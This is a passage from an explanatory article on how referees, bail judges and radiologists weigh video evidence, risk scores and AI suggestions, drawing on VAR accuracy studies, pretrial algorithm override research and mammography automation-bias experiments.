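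Teams lose most of their reviews. Shivakumar (2018), in *What Technology Says About Decision-Making*, counted 310 reversals in 1,201 reviews in Tests from 2009 to 2014, or 26%. ESPNcricinfo's *Which team uses the DRS best?* counted 325 in 1,141 after the 2017 rule change, or 28%. Captains may still be choosing well, since a wicket is valuable enough to justify a review with a small chance of success. The umpire's-call margin also lets some not-out decisions stand even when the ball was probably going to hit the stumps. But these counts leave out the decisions captains chose not to review, so they cannot show whether captains review too often or too rarely.

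## How referees use video and sensor evidence

In baseball and cricket, a wrong call usually stands unless a player asks for a review. Football teams don't normally have to ask, because a video assistant referee checks every goal, penalty incident and possible straight red card. The referee still makes the final decision, but often after hearing the assistant's opinion and watching clips the assistant has chosen.

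### From the check to the final decision

IFAB's *Video Assistant Referee (VAR) protocol* requires the referee to decide first, as if there were no video. Letting play continue counts as a decision. A review then has up to four steps:

1. *Check.* The video assistant watches the incident from several angles and at different speeds. If there is no sign of a clear and obvious error, the assistant usually says nothing.
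2. *Recommendation.* If there probably was such an error, the assistant tells the referee and can recommend a review. Only the referee can start one.
3. *Evidence.* On a matter of judgment, such as the force of a tackle, the referee normally watches replays on a monitor beside the pitch. The assistant selects the angle and speed, and the referee may ask for others. On a matter of fact, such as a player's position, the referee usually relies on what the assistant reports.
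4. *Final decision.* The referee keeps or changes the original call.

IFAB also lets referees check a factual call on the monitor if this will help "sell" the decision, so a visit to the monitor does not always mean the referee is in doubt.

Referees may already know which decision the video assistant favours before they watch the footage. In a Dutch league match in March 2019, the referee showed VVV-Venlo's Moreno Rutten a yellow card. The video assistant told him that the foul deserved a red, and he watched the footage and sent Rutten off, according to Football Legal's *KNVB Disciplinary Committee, 7 March 2019, no 1819-248, Mr Rutten (VVV-Venlo)*. The footage alone may have convinced him, or the assistant's opinion may have influenced how he saw it.

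The referee's first decision can also determine whether the video assistant may intervene. In the 2026 World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland, the referee booked Argentina's Leandro Paredes for a challenge on Breel Embolo, who had faked the foul. A new rule allows a review when a card is shown to a player on the wrong team, so the assistant could recommend one, and the referee gave Embolo a second yellow card and sent him off. James Robson of AP explained that the card for Paredes made this possible. If the referee had given only a free kick, that rule would not have allowed a review, even with the same footage.

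### What the technology can settle

Tracking systems can measure, within a margin of error, whether an attacker was in an offside position, and a sensor in the ball can register a touch. Officials make mistakes when they treat these readings as more precise than they are, or when they link a touch to the wrong player or moment, which was the risk with Croatia's disallowed goal against Portugal.

Officials can also go wrong by treating a measurement as if it settled the whole decision. A player in an offside position commits an offence only by becoming involved in play, for example by interfering with an opponent, and the referee has to judge whether that happened. Radio Royal's *Is interfering with play the most difficult area of refereeing right now* reports seven goals in seven weeks with an attacker in an offside position. Officials changed the original decision in only two of those cases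 after the video assistant intervened. In a separate case, an independent panel decided that a disallowed goal by Virgil van Dijk should have stood, but that the video assistant was right not to intervene.

In handball decisions, slow motion can show whether the ball touched an arm, but the referee must decide whether the touch was an offence. IFAB tells officials to use slow motion mainly for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed to judge how forceful a foul was or whether a handball was an offence.

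No instrument measures intent or determines when an attack began. The main risk on these questions is that a clear picture makes an interpretation look like a fact. The decision can depend on the speed of the replay, where the clip starts and what the assistant says about it.

### How much accuracy improves

The best-known evidence in favour of video review is *Video assistant referees (VAR)* (Spitz, Wagemans and colleagues, 2021), which analysed 2,195 matches in 13 countries. Video assistants made 9,732 checks, with a median length of 22 seconds. These led to 795 reviews, or about one every three matches. The median review took 62 seconds when the referee used the monitor (534 reviews) and 15 seconds when the referee did not (261 reviews).

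The referees' first decisions were correct 92.1% of the time. After the video assistants' checks, 98.3% were correct. The error rate fell by nearly four-fifths, from 7.9% to 1.7%.

Other referees supplied the reference answers. According to *Psychology at the screen* (Walker, Staniforth and colleagues, 2026), the study used groups of five to ten referees and left out "grey zone" incidents on which they did not all agree. This makes the remaining answers more reliable but removes many of the incidents that people argue about. The 98.3% success rate therefore applies only to incidents with an agreed answer. IFAB, which introduced video review, helped fund the study.

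The figures cover incidents that a video assistant checked, and most of those checks did not lead to a review. If the 92.1% applied only to the 795 reviewed decisions, assistants would mostly have been recommending reviews of correct calls. The figures leave out unchecked decisions, such as fouls in midfield and most yellow cards, where accuracy may be much lower. Walker and colleagues cite a small study of seven matches in New Zealand in which referees got only 64% of 144 incidents right, though it used a different standard.

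Mistakes remain even with video review, by leagues' own counts. The Dutch football association found 26 in 2024–25 in situations where the video assistant could have intervened, according to Flashscore's *Dutch FA acknowledge 26 refereeing mistakes despite VAR presence*. That is about one every 12 matches. In England's Premier League, video review corrected an average of 113 mistakes a season in the first seven seasons it was used, and a panel counted 25 errors by video assistants in the seventh, according to Head Topics' *VAR debate grows as EFL Trophy adopts Football Video Support from January*.

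Even these totals omit some decisions that were wrong but not clearly wrong. In one case the English panel voted 5–0 that a penalty decision was incorrect, and then 3–2 that the error was not serious enough for the video assistant to intervene. That decision would count as a referee's mistake but not as a failure of video review.

### Why referees nearly always change their decision

Walker and colleagues used match reports from 1,520 Premier League games between 2021–22 and 2024–25 to count how often referees kept their original decision after going to the monitor. Referees went to the monitor 250 times, or about once every six games. In five cases the referee had not seen the incident, so there was no original decision to keep. In the other 245, referees changed their decision 233 times (95.1%) and kept it 12 times (4.9%).

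The researchers found no statistically significant difference between seasons, but 12 kept decisions are too few to rule out a difference. The estimated odds of keeping a decision in 2022–23 were 6.4 times those in 2024–25, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 56. Walker and colleagues say that nobody had established the reversal rate before, so it is hard to know whether English referees are unusual.

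A 95% reversal rate could mean that referees defer to their colleagues. It could also mean that video assistants send them to the monitor only when the original decision was wrong. Suppose that referees always reverse a decision that really was wrong. Both of these situations would then produce the English totals:

| | Assistants recommend well, referees judge independently | Assistants recommend less well, referees usually defer |
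|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that referees reversed | 233 | 196 |
| Correct decisions that referees reversed | 0 | 37 |
| Correct decisions that referees kept | 12 | 12 |

In the right-hand column, the assistants are wrong in 49 cases, and the referees follow them in 37 of these. The referees reject only 24% of the assistants' errors, compared with 100% in the left-hand column, but the reversal rate is the same in both.

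Selection probably explains much of the English figure. Refsplaining's *What training do video assistant referees receive?* describes a rule that officials tried in the early days of video review: a decision should stand if 20% of them thought it was correct. If assistants followed this rule perfectly, they would recommend a review only when more than 80% of officials thought the decision was wrong. A referee who judged the replay like a typical colleague, without deferring to the assistant, would then reverse more than 80% of these decisions. According to Head Topics, the Premier League also has the lowest intervention rate in Europe, which suggests that its assistants recommend few doubtful reviews.

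Dutch data suggest that referees reject some weak recommendations. Garretsen, Stoker and colleagues (2024), in *Who Rules in Times of the Video Assistant Referee?*, studied 531 top-division matches from 2019 to 2021. Younger and less experienced video assistants recommended more reviews, and referees more often kept their original decisions afterwards.

Each additional year of an assistant's experience went with 0.027 fewer recommended reviews per match and 0.022 fewer confirmed decisions. More reviews would produce more confirmed decisions even if referees treated every recommendation alike, but the similar size of the two effects suggests that most of the extra reviews recommended by less experienced assistants ended with the original decision standing. The researchers found no effect of the difference in rank between the two officials, so there is no sign that referees were dismissing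 junior colleagues because of their status. The Dutch count averaged almost one review per match, so it clearly includes far more than visits to the monitor and can't be compared with England's rate.

To tell whether referees defer to the video assistant or the assistant is good at selecting incidents for review, a league would need experts to judge each incident without knowing what the assistant recommended or what the referee finally decided. It could then calculate how often referees accepted good advice and rejected bad advice. The Premier League already has an independent panel that assesses important decisions, and Premier League (2026) publishes the outcomes. In the first 11 rounds of one season, the panel identified four missed interventions and two incorrect ones. But the number of incorrect interventions can reveal deference only when compared with the number of bad recommendations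 that referees rejected.

Researchers could directly test whether a colleague's recommendation anchors referees, or pulls their judgment towards it, by showing similar referees the same clips with a correct recommendation, a wrong one or none. The main experiments on video replays did not do this, because their referees had no video assistant advising them. A league could also include some correct decisions among the reviews in training matches and record how often referees kept them.

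### What slow motion does to a judgment

Concern about slow motion grew after a 2016 study by Caruso, Burns and Converse, who showed mock jurors security footage of a robber shooting a shop assistant. The odds of a unanimous first-degree murder verdict were four times higher in juries that saw only a slow-motion version. The researchers attributed the difference to slow motion making it seem as if the attacker had more time to think.

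Referees are more used to replays than jurors are, so Spitz and colleagues tested 88 elite referees from five European countries (*The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, 2018). The referees judged 60 tackles from real matches, half at normal speed and half at quarter speed. They saw each clip once and had ten seconds to choose no card, a yellow card or a red card. Two former international referees had already agreed on the reference answers, with help from European football's chief refereeing officer.

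Accuracy was almost the same in slow motion (63%) as at normal speed (61%, p = 0.11), but the referees chose more severe punishments in slow motion. For example, when a tackle deserved a yellow card, they more often gave a red card and less often gave no card. Slow motion therefore shifted their criterion towards severity without clearly improving their sensitivity.

In an earlier experiment by Spitz's group, slow motion did help referees judge more accurately whether there had been a foul, especially at corner kicks, where many players are in contact at once. It made no difference to their accuracy on cards. This supports IFAB's rule of using slow motion for facts and normal speed for intensity.

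Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video playback speed?*, also compared normal speed with quarter speed, using 80 elite English officials and 60 incidents, but got a different result. Speed affected the officials' decisions but did not consistently make them harsher. According to the University of Lincoln, officials judged yellow-card offences as less serious in slow motion and red-card offences as more serious. That would mean slow motion improved their sensitivity.

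In both experiments, red-card offences looked worse in slow motion, but the results for yellow-card offences differed. The difference matters because turning a deserved yellow card into a red one leaves a team with ten players. Neither experiment had a perfect standard for the correct decision. Mather and Breivik classified incidents by the original referee's decision, so their result shows closer agreement with an official who saw the incident live. The experts in the 2018 study could watch both speeds and knew the original decisions.

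Slow motion may affect referees less at a real monitor than in the 2018 experiment, because at a monitor they can ask to see both speeds. Caruso's team found that showing people both versions reduced the bias. Reminding referees that a clip is slow may not be enough, since people often correct too little for an influence they know about.

### Home crowds and the monitor

The monitor is usually near both teams' benches and often close to home supporters. Walker and colleagues suggest that this could make referees favour the home team. Their evidence is that nine of the 12 decisions that referees kept concerned the home team.

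The evidence for this is very weak. Referees kept 9 of 148 decisions about home teams (6.1%) and 3 of 97 about away teams (3.1%). After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that the odds of keeping a decision were 2.5 times as high for home teams, but the 95% interval runs from 0.6 to 9.8. They also classed at least one incident as a home-team decision because the home team had committed the foul. Keeping a decision about the home team could therefore help or hurt it, and the total of nine does not show how often each happened.

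Walker and colleagues propose moving the monitor into the players' tunnel. This might be worth trying because it would be cheap, but their data do not show that it would make decisions fairer.

The evidence of home bias is stronger for added time, which video assistants do not review. Kocsoy, whose work Walker and colleagues summarise, studied 3,550 matches from six European leagues, all with one team leading by a single goal at the end of normal time. Referees allowed 44 seconds less added time when the home team led than when the away team led. With a crowd present, the difference was 50 seconds. So even if video review removed all bias from penalties and red cards, referees could still favour the home team in other decisions.

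### Three disputes at the 2026 World Cup

Egypt were leading Argentina 1–0 in the round of 16 when Mostafa Ziko scored in the 58th minute. The video assistant recommended a review because Egypt's Marwan Attia had stepped on Lisandro Martínez's foot earlier in the move, more than 80 metres from where Ziko scored. The referee disallowed the goal, and Argentina eventually won 3–2.

FIFA held that an attack has no fixed limit in time or distance. Angela Schneider and Guanpeng Zhou of Western University report that two former Premier League referees disagreed about the decision. Chris Foy thought the play was one continuous move because the ball kept going forward, while Mark Clattenburg thought too much time and distance separated the foul from the goal. Schneider and Zhou's article gives the interval as 17 seconds in one place and nearly a minute in another, a discrepancy that timing the play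 could resolve, though it could not determine how long a foul continues to matter.

Schneider and Zhou propose ending the review period once possession, positions and the chance to challenge have all "genuinely reset". This sensibly describes what referees should consider, but it might not have settled the argument. If Egypt kept the ball throughout, possession never changed, although the players' positions had changed completely and Argentina may have had chances to win the ball back. Egypt also objected that the referee did not go to the monitor for a late penalty appeal by Mohamed Salah. FIFA said the defender had played the ball before making normal contact.

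In the quarter-final between Norway and England, the objection was that the review did not go back far enough. Torbjørn Heggem scored for Norway in the 55th minute after a corner, but replays showed that Erling Haaland had pushed England's Elliot Anderson to the ground before the corner was in play. A clarification that IFAB (2026) had approved on 31 May for this World Cup allowed officials to review a clear offence of this kind if it directly affected a goal. They decided that it had, because Haaland was still involved as the corner came in. The referee cancelled the goal and ordered Norway to retake the corner. Norway lost 2–1 after extra time.

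Anderson and Haaland had been jostling before the push, but the review did not appear to include the jostling, so critics could fairly ask whether Anderson had also committed an offence. Provocation would not excuse a push, so the decision is easy to defend if Haaland's was the only clear foul, but harder if the officials never looked at what Anderson did. Even if the video shows the push clearly, whether England would have prevented the goal without it is also a judgment.

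The referee showed the American striker Folarin Balogun a red card only after a video review that included slowed-down footage. Big Technology's *Automation Makes The World Cup Worse* argues that slow motion made the contact look like a different kind of blow, and points out that officials should generally judge intensity at normal speed. FIFA suspended Balogun's one-match ban after President Donald Trump reportedly urged it to review the punishment. Belgium, the United States' next opponents, objected, and UEFA, European football's governing body, criticised the move.

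Outsiders have to infer the official view of the foul from the outcome. The referee judged that it deserved a sending-off, and FIFA suspended Balogun's ban but left the red card on his record, so it did not declare the referee wrong. Using slow motion does not prove a mistake either, because IFAB allows it for finding the point of contact. The objection would be much stronger if the referee had judged the force of the challenge without seeing it at normal speed. Schneider and Zhou want FIFA to publish a note after each important review, giving the timing and distance of the incident and the standard that officials applied. If the note also listed the clips the referee watched and their speeds, outsiders could check whether the officials had followed the slow-motion rule.

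## How judges and radiologists use automated advice

Judges and radiologists can receive automated advice before they decide, whereas a football referee who walks to the monitor has already made a decision. In many American courts, a bail judge first reads a program's assessment of the defendant, and a radiologist may see a program's marks on a scan while still looking for a tumour. In courts and hospitals, unlike in line calling, people may also never learn what the right answer was.

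When judges see advice before giving an answer, its influence is hard to measure because there is no earlier answer to compare with the final one. Researchers need similar cases in which judges didn't see the advice. The timing may also change how much people rely on it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) cites evidence that people follow a recommendation more closely when they see it at the start than when they see it after giving a provisional answer.

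### What nobody learns about a detained defendant

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what conditions. One common condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must post to go home. According to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), many states use algorithms to predict whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Researchers call either outcome misconduct.

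Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 15%. A program would also have released 80, including 70 whom the judge released and ten whom the judge detained. Court records show that eight of the shared 70 committed misconduct, but not what the other ten would have done if released. The program's rate could be anywhere from 10%, if all ten would have behaved, to 22.5%, if none would have, so it could be better or much worse than the judge's.

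More data of the same kind will not solve this unobserved-outcome problem. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) replaced the missing outcomes with the most and least favourable assumptions about every detained defendant. Under those assumptions, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Like the researchers, judges can't see whether a person they detained would have shown up for court voluntarily, so they get no sign when they detain someone wrongly. They may hear about a wrongful release, perhaps on the evening news.

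### Bail judges who overrule the program

Angelova and her colleagues avoided most of the problem in their study of a large mid-Atlantic city. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's program scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for new arrests, about 16% of cases, and release for everyone else.

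Judges overrode 18% of all recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain. The program still influenced their decisions, as the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the threshold where its recommendation switched from release to detention.

The researchers' solution depends on how the court assigned cases. Judges worked in shifts, so defendants arrested at about the same time got a judge more or less at random. A judge who released everyone would therefore have shown how all defendants behave when free. No judge did that, but some came close. The researchers plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released against the share that judge released, drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%.

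The line implied that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if released, and 13.8% of those the program would release. The researchers repeated this for other cut-offs, which let them compare each judge with a program that released the same share of defendants. A judge therefore did not count as less accurate merely for being stricter or more lenient than the program.

On average, the misconduct rate among people judges released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been among the people the program would have released. About 90% of the judges did worse than the program when they used their discretion. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

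The averages show how an experienced judge could do no better than chance. The researchers describe the 2.4 points as a 15% increase, which implies that about 16% of released defendants committed misconduct. If a judge had chosen whom to detain at random, the rate among those released should have been the same as for all defendants, 14.7%.

Money bail may explain part of this. Defendants who could not pay stayed in jail, so when a judge set money bail, release depended partly on defendants' finances, and having savings does not necessarily make a defendant safer. The weaker judges set money bail more often and had worse results among the defendants released on it. The better judges more often attached conditions such as drug treatment or counselling.

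The weaker judges also gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an address in another state, and too little to the aggravating factors that court staff had noted. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges became less willing to release other defendants. Their release rate had fallen by about 12 percentage points two work periods later, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024). The extra detentions had no detectable effect on the misconduct rate among those released.

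The other 10% of judges beat the program. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified these judges by counting overrides. They seem to have made better use of facts that the program ignored. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

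These results depend on the extended line. Its estimate of 14.7% has a standard error of 1.0 percentage point, so the true figure could plausibly be as high as 16.7%. In that case the average judge would have done slightly better than a lottery, though possibly still worse than the program. Other ways of drawing the line gave similar conclusions, and one put the figure lower, at 13.5%, which would mean the judges did worse.

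A bigger limit is that these judges had little information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they usually asked the defendant nothing. Judges who question defendants and hear proper arguments from lawyers might have more to add.

Other research suggests that the problem extends beyond one city. In a New York City study covered in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This is consistent with the 90% figure because Rambachan's estimate is a minimum, and a judge can be less accurate than a program without repeating the same kind of mistake.

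### When judges want something the score does not measure

Bail law in the mid-Atlantic city gave judges a single aim, so a higher misconduct rate at the same release rate was clearly worse. Sentencing is harder to assess because judges may also consider how much punishment an offender deserves.

Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing people convicted of felonies. According to the summary in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to offenders with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores. But there was no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration, and judges used the scores less over time.

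Judges were consistently reluctant to accept harsh recommendations for young offenders and lenient ones for older offenders. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a score built to predict reoffending will rate them as risky. But many judges see youth as a reason for mercy, because a 19-year-old may be less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing.

Whether those departures were errors depends on what a sentence is for. If its only purpose is to prevent crime, the judges undermined a useful tool, but if it should also reflect blame, they were correcting for something the score left out. Crime statistics can show how much the leniency increased crime, if at all, but not whether it was justified. This suggests that a state should decide what sentences are for before buying a score, to avoid paying for predictions that its judges consider only partly relevant.

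Departing from a score out of mercy is different from doing so because of better information. The Virginia judges may have been right about what young offenders deserve, but nothing in the results suggests that they were better than the score at predicting which of them would reoffend.

### Does a recommendation give judges cover?

A risk score predicts what a defendant will do. A recommendation adds a suggested decision for the judge, so someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) used about 131,000 bail cases from Kentucky to separate the effects of recommendations from those of scores.

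Kentucky used the same method to calculate risk scores from March 2011 to June 2013. Court staff converted each score into a risk level (low, moderate or high) and could tell the judge this level by telephone. In June 2011 a new law added a recommendation that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, so their cases show what would probably have happened to the others without the recommendation.

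The change was ambitious. About 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been waiving money bail for only about 32% of defendants. The law recommended leniency for defendants with fewer than 14 points, whereas a limit of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing.

With the recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. Judges could already learn the risk level, which suggests that the recommendation did more than inform them. They still departed from it in roughly half the cases. To do so, they only had to give a reason, and "flight risk" was enough.

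Some judges might have ignored the risk levels until the law required judges to consider them. Albright tested this by looking at cases near the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the level changed but the recommendation did not. The results suggested that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, she estimated that the recommendation alone increased leniency by 30% to 40% near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Leniency also rose by about 15 points for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whom judges could have recognized as low risk without the program.

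Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a defendant commits a crime after release, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature that wrote it, while a judge who ignored a warning is easier to blame. For example, after a man given low bail in Milwaukee committed a lethal crime, a district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not fit the risk assessment.

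The data are consistent with this, but judges could have had other motives. Some might have thought they should do what the legislature wanted, and others might have preferred not to give a reason. Albright is more careful in the paper's current abstract than in the 2025 version, no longer mentioning liability and concluding only that recommendations change the cost of certain decisions.

Judges' behaviour before elections gives the blame theory some support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges seem to have been protecting themselves, although they may have wanted to look tough on crime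 regardless of what the program recommended.

Even a large change in bail decisions may have little effect on who goes home. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), pretrial release in Kentucky would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation, but it rose by only 4. Much of the shortfall arose because judges departed from the recommendations. Another likely reason is that some defendants who were spared money bail would have paid it and gone home anyway.

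### Trials that show the score to some judges and not others

Kentucky's law took effect everywhere at once, so a randomised trial gives a cleaner comparison. The first such trial of a pretrial risk score took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, and used the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which adds up points for nine risk factors. Imai and his co-authors compared cases in which the judge received the PSA with cases in which the judge did not.

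*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) found, in preliminary data, that the score had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The score may have made judges less harsh towards women and stricter with men rated as risky, but Imai's team called this evidence only suggestive.

A judge can agree with a score most of the time without being influenced by it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports that judges who received the PSA followed its recommendations 70% of the time. If showing judges the score barely changes their decisions, they would have made most of the same decisions without it, and the 70% figure would overstate how much they rely on it.

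When judges see a risk score before they decide, a trial can measure the score's effect by randomly choosing the cases in which it is shown. If defendants miss court equally often whether or not the judge sees the score, it has probably made little difference to attendance. But the trial still can't show which of the jailed defendants would have returned to court if released.

*Triage Score* (2026) is based on a second randomised trial of the PSA, in Utah. It also uses generative AI to account for what police wrote in their sworn statements about each arrest. Judges can read these statements, but ordinary court data leave them out. Without them, researchers might credit a judge with good instincts when the judge had relied on information in the statements.

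In the study, "release" refers to the judge's decision, and a defendant whom the judge releases may stay in jail because of other charges. Such a person cannot skip court, so counting them as free would make the released group look safer than it is.

### Two readings of the same scan

Radiologists usually have a better chance than judges of learning whether they were right. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, and a missed tumour often shows up later. But many patients with a clear scan never have a more definitive test, so researchers often have to use other experts' opinions as the reference answer.

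*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that predates the current generation of AI systems. Professional radiologists read cases with and without a program's predictions, and with and without contextual information about the patient. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the predictions did not.

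Agarwal's team traced this to two errors. Radiologists gave the program's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading. The second error is easy to make because two opinions feel like twice the evidence, even when both come from the same image and the same shadow could make both wrong.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A doctor finds the scan suspicious for 80% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't. A program is exactly as good. Bayes' rule then gives the odds of disease after both have looked:

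$$\frac{\Pr(D\mid R,M)}{\Pr(\bar D\mid R,M)}=\frac{\Pr(D)}{\Pr(\bar D)}\times\frac{\Pr(R\mid D)}{\Pr(R\mid\bar D)}\times\frac{\Pr(M\mid R,D)}{\Pr(M\mid R,\bar D)}$$

*D* means the patient has the disease and *D̄* means the patient does not. *R* is the doctor's reading and *M* is the program's. The odds of disease start at 1 to 9. The doctor's suspicion multiplies them by 80/20, or 4, which gives 4 to 9, a 31% chance of disease.

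Doctors can get the last fraction wrong. If the program's errors were independent of the doctor's, its flag would multiply the odds by another 4, raising them to 16:9, a 64% chance of disease. But suppose the program flags 90% of the diseased patients whom the doctor finds suspicious, and 60% of the healthy ones. The flag then multiplies the odds by only 90/60, or 1.5, and the chance of disease is 40%.

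| Doctor | Program | Patients with the disease | Patients without it | True chance of disease | Chance if readings were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | Flags | 72 | 108 | 40% | 64% |
| Suspicious | Clear | 8 | 72 | 10% | 10% |
| Clear | Flags | 8 | 72 | 10% | 10% |
| Clear | Clear | 12 | 648 | 1.8% | 0.7% |

A doctor who assumes independence is too confident whenever the program agrees. If an operation is justified only when disease is more likely than not, this doctor would operate on all 180 patients in the top row, 108 of whom are healthy. For patients in the bottom row, the doctor would underestimate the risk of missing a disease by more than half.

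Giving the program less weight doesn't solve the problem, although it can hide it. Suppose the doctor lets a flag multiply the odds of disease by only 1.5. That happens to give the right answer, 40%, when the doctor is also suspicious. But if the doctor gives a "clear" verdict equally little weight, that verdict multiplies the odds by two-thirds when it should divide them by four. The doctor then puts the chance of disease in the second row at 23%, when it is really 10%.

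In this example, telling the doctor to trust the program more would improve decisions when the two disagree and make them worse when they agree. This may be why the radiologists gained so little. The example also suggests why a patient's history can help more than a second look at the image. Information about a fever or an earlier operation is less likely to mislead the doctor in the same way the scan did.

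Agarwal and his colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these errors, each case should usually go either to a human or to the program, and rarely to a human with the program's help. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reports that Rajpurkar and the cardiologist Eric Topol later made a similar case in a 2025 editorial calling for a clear separation of roles. Rajpurkar also co-wrote the earlier study, so the editorial is not independent support for its finding.

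### Wrong suggestions in mammography

The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave the program too little weight on average. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found that radiologists followed wrong automated suggestions far too often.

Their 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Each scan came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong, as Physician's Weekly reported. AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* gives the share of scans that the radiologists rated correctly:

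| Radiologist's experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The supposed program gave the right suggestion on 28 of the 40 scans, or 70%. If the percentages in the table apply to those scans, the inexperienced radiologists were right on about 62% and the very experienced ones on about 71%. The least experienced group would then have done better by copying every suggestion, and the most experienced group, with decades of practice, would have done about one percentage point better than by copying.

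That comparison is a little unfair to the radiologists. They can disagree about a BI-RADS category even without a machine, so some errors after a wrong suggestion would have happened anyway. The table doesn't show how many, because it doesn't include unaided ratings of the same scans. The researchers also planted errors in 30% of the test cases, after a run of ten correct suggestions. The results therefore show how strongly a wrong suggestion can influence radiologists, but not how often they make errors in an ordinary clinic.

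A more recent experiment recorded where radiologists looked. When the program missed a cancer, the share of cancers the typical radiologist detected fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Radiologists also looked at the scans less thoroughly, with fewer fixations and shorter gazes, which is direct evidence of automation bias.

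False alarms also add reading time. Scans with four or more marks took 34 seconds to read, compared with 25 seconds for scans with none.

Experiments with planted errors can't show whether using AI in a screening programme finds more cancers, because a good program may rarely make those errors. Large studies published in 2025 compared detection with and without AI. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of more than 100,000 women, a program's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read each mammogram. This approach detected about 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, and radiologists did about 44% less reading. In PRAIM, a study of routine screening in Germany, detection was about 18% higher when radiologists chose to use a program. One feature of that program warned radiologists only after they had marked a suspicious scan as normal, so the feature was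 more like a review in tennis than like advice.

These studies are good evidence that AI can help in breast screening. They are weaker evidence that radiologists have learned to weigh its advice, because the Swedish system also changed who read which scans, and the German radiologists chose when to use the program. Both groups gained partly by arranging the work differently, roughly as Agarwal's team had recommended.

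### Are the departures informed, biased or random?

The best evidence on how well judges override automated advice comes from the mid-Atlantic city, where most judges' overrides were close to random or worse. These judges also showed bias in the broad sense, reacting to out-of-state addresses and unrelated violent cases. A minority of the city's judges made informed overrides. Virginia judges departed from the advice in a clear pattern, but it probably reflected their idea of justice more than skill at prediction.

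Radiologists seem to give good predictions too little weight and to accept too many wrong ones. Both findings could be true, because radiologists may be unable to tell good advice from bad. The Dratsch experiment suggests that experience helps, since very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. But in the bail study, the good and weak judges had similar years of experience. One plausible reason for the difference is that radiologists find out about at least some of the cancers they miss, while judges never find out whether a defendant they detained would have come to court.

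Angelova and her colleagues cite mixed results from other professions. Managers who often overrode a hiring test hired worse employees, and most departures from guidelines on treating an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives were less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines didn't apply.

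The case for discretion is that some people demonstrably have knowledge the program lacks. If a court forced every judge to follow the recommendation, it would lose the better decisions of judges who beat the program on both accuracy and fairness. It would also turn the designers' choices into policy. Kentucky's 14-point limit was a political decision about how many people should have to pay to leave jail, and a judge who disagreed with it was not making a prediction error. A defendant may also present facts that no form covers.

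The argument against letting judges override the program is that they make many more bad overrides than good ones. In the bail study, replacing the average judge's choices with the program's would have reduced misconduct without jailing more people. Only about one judge in ten uses discretion as well as its defenders say a wise judge could.

On prediction alone, the evidence favours the program as the default for bail decisions like those in the mid-Atlantic city. It supports much less reliance on a program in sentencing, where the score measures only part of what judges must decide. Letting only the good judges override the program in bail cases would be difficult, because the researchers' estimates were generally too imprecise to identify those judges reliably. The good judges had similar demographics, politics and experience to the rest. They were much less likely to have worked in law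 enforcement, the only notable difference in background, but a court could hardly use that to decide who may override.

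## What improves reliance in experiments

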